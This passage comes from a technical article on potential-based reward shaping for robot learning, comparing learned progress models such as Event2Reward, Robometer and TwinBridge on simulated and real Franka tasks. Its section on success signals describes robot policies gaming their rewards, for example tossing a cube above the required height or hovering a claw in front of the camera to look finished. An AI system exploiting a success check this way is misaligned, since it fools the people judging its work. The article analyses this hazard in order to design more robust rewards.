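| Success only | 36.8 ± 6.8 | 47.4 ± 3.1 | 66.4 ± 3.4 | 26.8 ± 8.8 |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 ± 4.8 | 57.6 ± 6.1 | 64.0 ± 3.9 | 31.7 ± 4.9 |
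| With Robometer | 34.0 ± 5.0 | 60.6 ± 6.5 | 56.4 ± 5.7 | 40.9 ± 19.0 |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9 ± 6.9 | 72.2 ± 3.0 | 76.3 ± 3.6 | 54.6 ± 8.7 |

Robometer and Robo-Dopamine both fell below the success-only reward on Spatial and Goal. Three of these four deficits are no larger than about one standard error, so they may be due to chance. Robometer's deficit of 9.9 points on Goal is more than three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

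Robometer's shaping slowed learning on Goal. Average success first reached 50 percent after about 107,000 steps with the success reward alone, and after 162,000 with the shaping added. The shaping cannot have made a worse policy optimal, because it met the theorem's conditions on discounting and episode endings. But a misleading potential sent the robot to less useful places, and the robot had not gathered enough experience to correct this before training ended.

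The comparison is less fair to Robo-Dopamine. Nie and colleagues followed its standard procedure and adapted it with one demonstration per task, while Robometer and Event2Reward each had an average of 20 attempts per task. Nie and colleagues also used only Robo-Dopamine's comparison with the start image, a restriction that lowered success from 85.0 to 65.7 percent in Robo-Dopamine's own ablation. The full system may therefore perform much better than the simplified version in the table.

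### What makes the potential useful

In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues kept the network, starting weights and shaping formula the same and changed only the labels in the last stage of training. They tested the resulting potentials on four LIBERO-10 tasks and averaged the success rate over the whole practice period. The average was 19.6 percent with time labels alone and 36.7 percent when they added the annotated stalls and setbacks. Adding preferences for successful attempts over failed ones gave 19.4 percent, so these preferences did not help.

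But the network trained on preferences correctly distinguished success from failure in 95 percent of held-out pairs. It had learned which attempt was better as a whole, while shaping depends on the change in progress from one moment to the next. A good success detector may therefore be a poor source of shaping rewards.

When trained on the annotated events without time labels, the network learned to lower its estimate after a setback, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt. This left the shaping reward almost zero, so the robot had little more than the success reward to learn from. Average success was 8.3 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the success reward alone, though both varied widely between seeds.

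Even the best combination left many errors. On held-out attempts in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it, the network gave later frames a lower value than the frame before the loss in only 54 percent of comparisons, up from 42 percent with time labels alone. An imperfect potential can therefore speed up learning considerably, as long as something else decides whether the task is done.

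### Thirty minutes on real robots

The same approach worked on six real tasks with a Franka arm. Nie and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes of practice, including resets and reward computation, in three runs per task. A person judged success. On three insertion tasks (a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector), success averaged 60.0 percent with Event2Reward, 37.8 percent with Robometer and 23.3 percent with the success reward alone. On three tasks with bowls, buttons and toy vegetables, the rates were 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 percent, in the same order.

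Robometer's shaping helped here, although it had slowed learning on LIBERO's Goal tasks. How much a potential helps depends on the task, so a good average over many tasks does not guarantee that it will help on the next one.

The robots' half hour of learning built on earlier demonstrations. Each insertion task started with 20 demonstrations and 10 human-assisted attempts, and the other three tasks started from a policy that had already learned from 20 demonstrations. Adapting the reward took less work. It required ten recordings per task, and a person annotated the five imperfect ones in about a minute.

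### Shaping with deliberately wrong labels

Müller and Kudenko tested in simulation how bad a potential can be before it does more harm than good, using potentials learned from a small vision-language model. The model compared pairs of images and picked the one closer to the goal, and a second network turned these preferences into a potential. They capped the potential at 0.9, below the success reward of 1, and set it to zero at terminal states, so a step that reached the goal and ended the attempt always received a reward of at least 0.1.

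The model compared the images poorly, choosing correctly in 48 to 75 percent of comparisons, depending on the task. Always choosing the first image would have been correct in 49.5 percent. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, regardless of which image was placed second.

Used as a potential, these preferences still sped up learning on most tasks, and they helped slightly on the two tasks where the answers were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the output of a network trained on such preferences directly to the success reward, it interfered with learning on three of five tasks, because the model's mistakes created incentives that more training could not remove.

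Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program whose error rate they could set. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential encouraged the robot to keep a door closed, the robot eventually learned to open it. It learned more slowly at first than a robot trained on the success reward alone, but later overtook it. They suggest that even misdirected shaping made exploration more efficient. The result comes from one task, with a robot that could always recover, so it doesn't contradict Robometer's slowdown on LIBERO.

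### Shaping without a task reward

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) trains a network to predict how far along an image is between the start and the goal of an expert video. In the paper's equations, the robot's only reward is the discounted difference in this prediction. The paper cites the 1999 theorem as a guarantee of policy invariance, but the equations include no task reward whose optimal policy could be preserved.

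ProgAgent nevertheless learned simulated tasks with success rates of 73 to 99 percent. The potential left over at the end of each attempt may have encouraged the robot to finish near the goal, but it would also reward finishing near a false goal.

The system has a separate defence called "push-back", which trains the network to give low, uncertain predictions for images from the robot's own attempts. Removing push-back lowered success substantially. But it applies to successful attempts as well as failures because the network has no success labels. As the robot improves, its images look more like the expert's, and the two parts of the loss push predictions for similar images in opposite directions. GCR avoids this conflict by using only the ends of failed attempts as negative examples.

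### A record of credited progress

*TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses false goals by giving credit for events in a fixed order. The robots do laboratory work, such as moving a tube from a rack into a centrifuge. Moving towards the centrifuge counts only after the gripper has secured the tube and lifted it clear of the rack, so an empty gripper should earn nothing for moving there. A visual network learns from simulator labels to recognize these events on the real robot.

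The program records each event once and adds further credit only when the robot beats its best progress so far. If C is the total credit after t steps, the potential is C/γᵗ. The shaping reward then simplifies:

γΦ(next) − Φ(current) = (new C − old C) / γᵗ

The reward is zero unless the robot earns new credit. Waiting therefore brings no reward or penalty, and neither does pulling a tube out and pushing it back in. The robot is also not penalized for losing progress, since the record never removes credit during an attempt. If the visual network wrongly detects a grasp, that error stays in the record too.

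When an attempt ends, the program sets the potential to zero, so the last shaping reward subtracts C/γᵗ. After discounting, this exactly cancels all the credit the robot received. The subtraction is essential because dividing by γᵗ makes the potential grow without limit. If an attempt never ended, the discounted potential would not shrink to zero as it does for an ordinary potential, and the robot would keep its credit. The subtraction can also be large. With γ = 0.99, a credit of 1 becomes a penalty of about 20 at step 300.

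On five real tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 92 percent of its last ten practice attempts with this reward, compared with 44 percent with a success-only reward in the same learning framework. Starting from a policy trained in simulation raised the average with this reward to 98 percent. People could correct the robot during practice, but it achieved the reported successes without help. The improvement comes from the whole reward, including the ordered events, so these results do not show how much the discount contributed.

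### Who decides that the task is done

Once a program uses the safe form, errors in the potential only slow learning, but an error in the success signal can change which policy is best.

| Source of success | How a robot can fool it | Does the potential make the same mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or simulator state | It meets the measured condition in an unintended way, for example by tossing a cube above the required height | Not necessarily |
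| Person | It makes the task look finished from where the person is watching | Possibly, if the camera has the same view |
| Separate detector | It finds images that the detector misreads | Possibly, if both rely on the same visual cues |
| Same progress model | It finds any state with progress above the threshold | Always |

A person is usually the most flexible judge but has to attend every attempt. People can also misjudge an attempt when their view hides part of it, as happened with the simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera. And they apply whatever definition of success the experimenters chose. Nie and colleagues counted a memory module as inserted even if its retaining clips were open, so their reward gave the robot no reason to close them.

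Early in training, when real successes are rare, many of the successes an automatic detector reports can be false. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts succeed, and a detector accepts all five but also accepts 5 percent of the failures. It then reports nearly as many false successes as real ones. The test of Robo-Dopamine's model had a much more favorable mix, with successes making up a third of the attempts. Those attempts were also fixed recordings, whereas a robot that learns from a detector repeats whatever the detector accepts.

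A separate detector is safer than the progress model's own threshold if the two make different mistakes. For example, a detector that measures the cube's height can reject the empty gripper even when the progress model gives it 0.96. The detector would add little if it and the progress model both relied mainly on the arm.

### What carries over to VIP and LIV

The whole reward formula still applies. The theorem holds for any potential, so a designer can use VIP's or LIV's existing network, add a success reward from another source, match the shaping discount to the agent's and set the final state's potential to zero, all without retraining the network.

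These numbers do not carry over between models because the models use different scales. Progress models run from 0 to 1, which limits how much a false goal can earn relative to a success reward of 1. Suppose γ = 0.98, a false goal with progress 0.9 is one step away, and the real goal is 50 equal steps away. Even the plain difference plus the success reward then slightly favors the real goal, which earns 1.01 against 0.90 for the false goal. If the real goal is 60 steps away, the false goal earns more, 0.90 against 0.89. VIP's distances have no fixed scale and LIV's values span 100 points, so a success reward of 1 may be far too small for them, and matching the discount matters more than it does for a progress model.

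VIP's S is negative, so it rewards every ending. A designer could prevent this by dividing S by a typical starting distance and adding 1, which would put most states between 0 and 1 and make Müller and Kudenko's cap easy to apply. But rescaling does not correct false goals, and the VIP loss still contains nothing like Event2Reward's annotated setbacks.

Robo-Dopamine uses the potential itself to detect success, a shortcut that would work poorly with both VIP and LIV. VIP has no natural threshold for success. LIV scored the blue cube's stack above the red one's, so a threshold could reward the wrong stack more often than the correct one.
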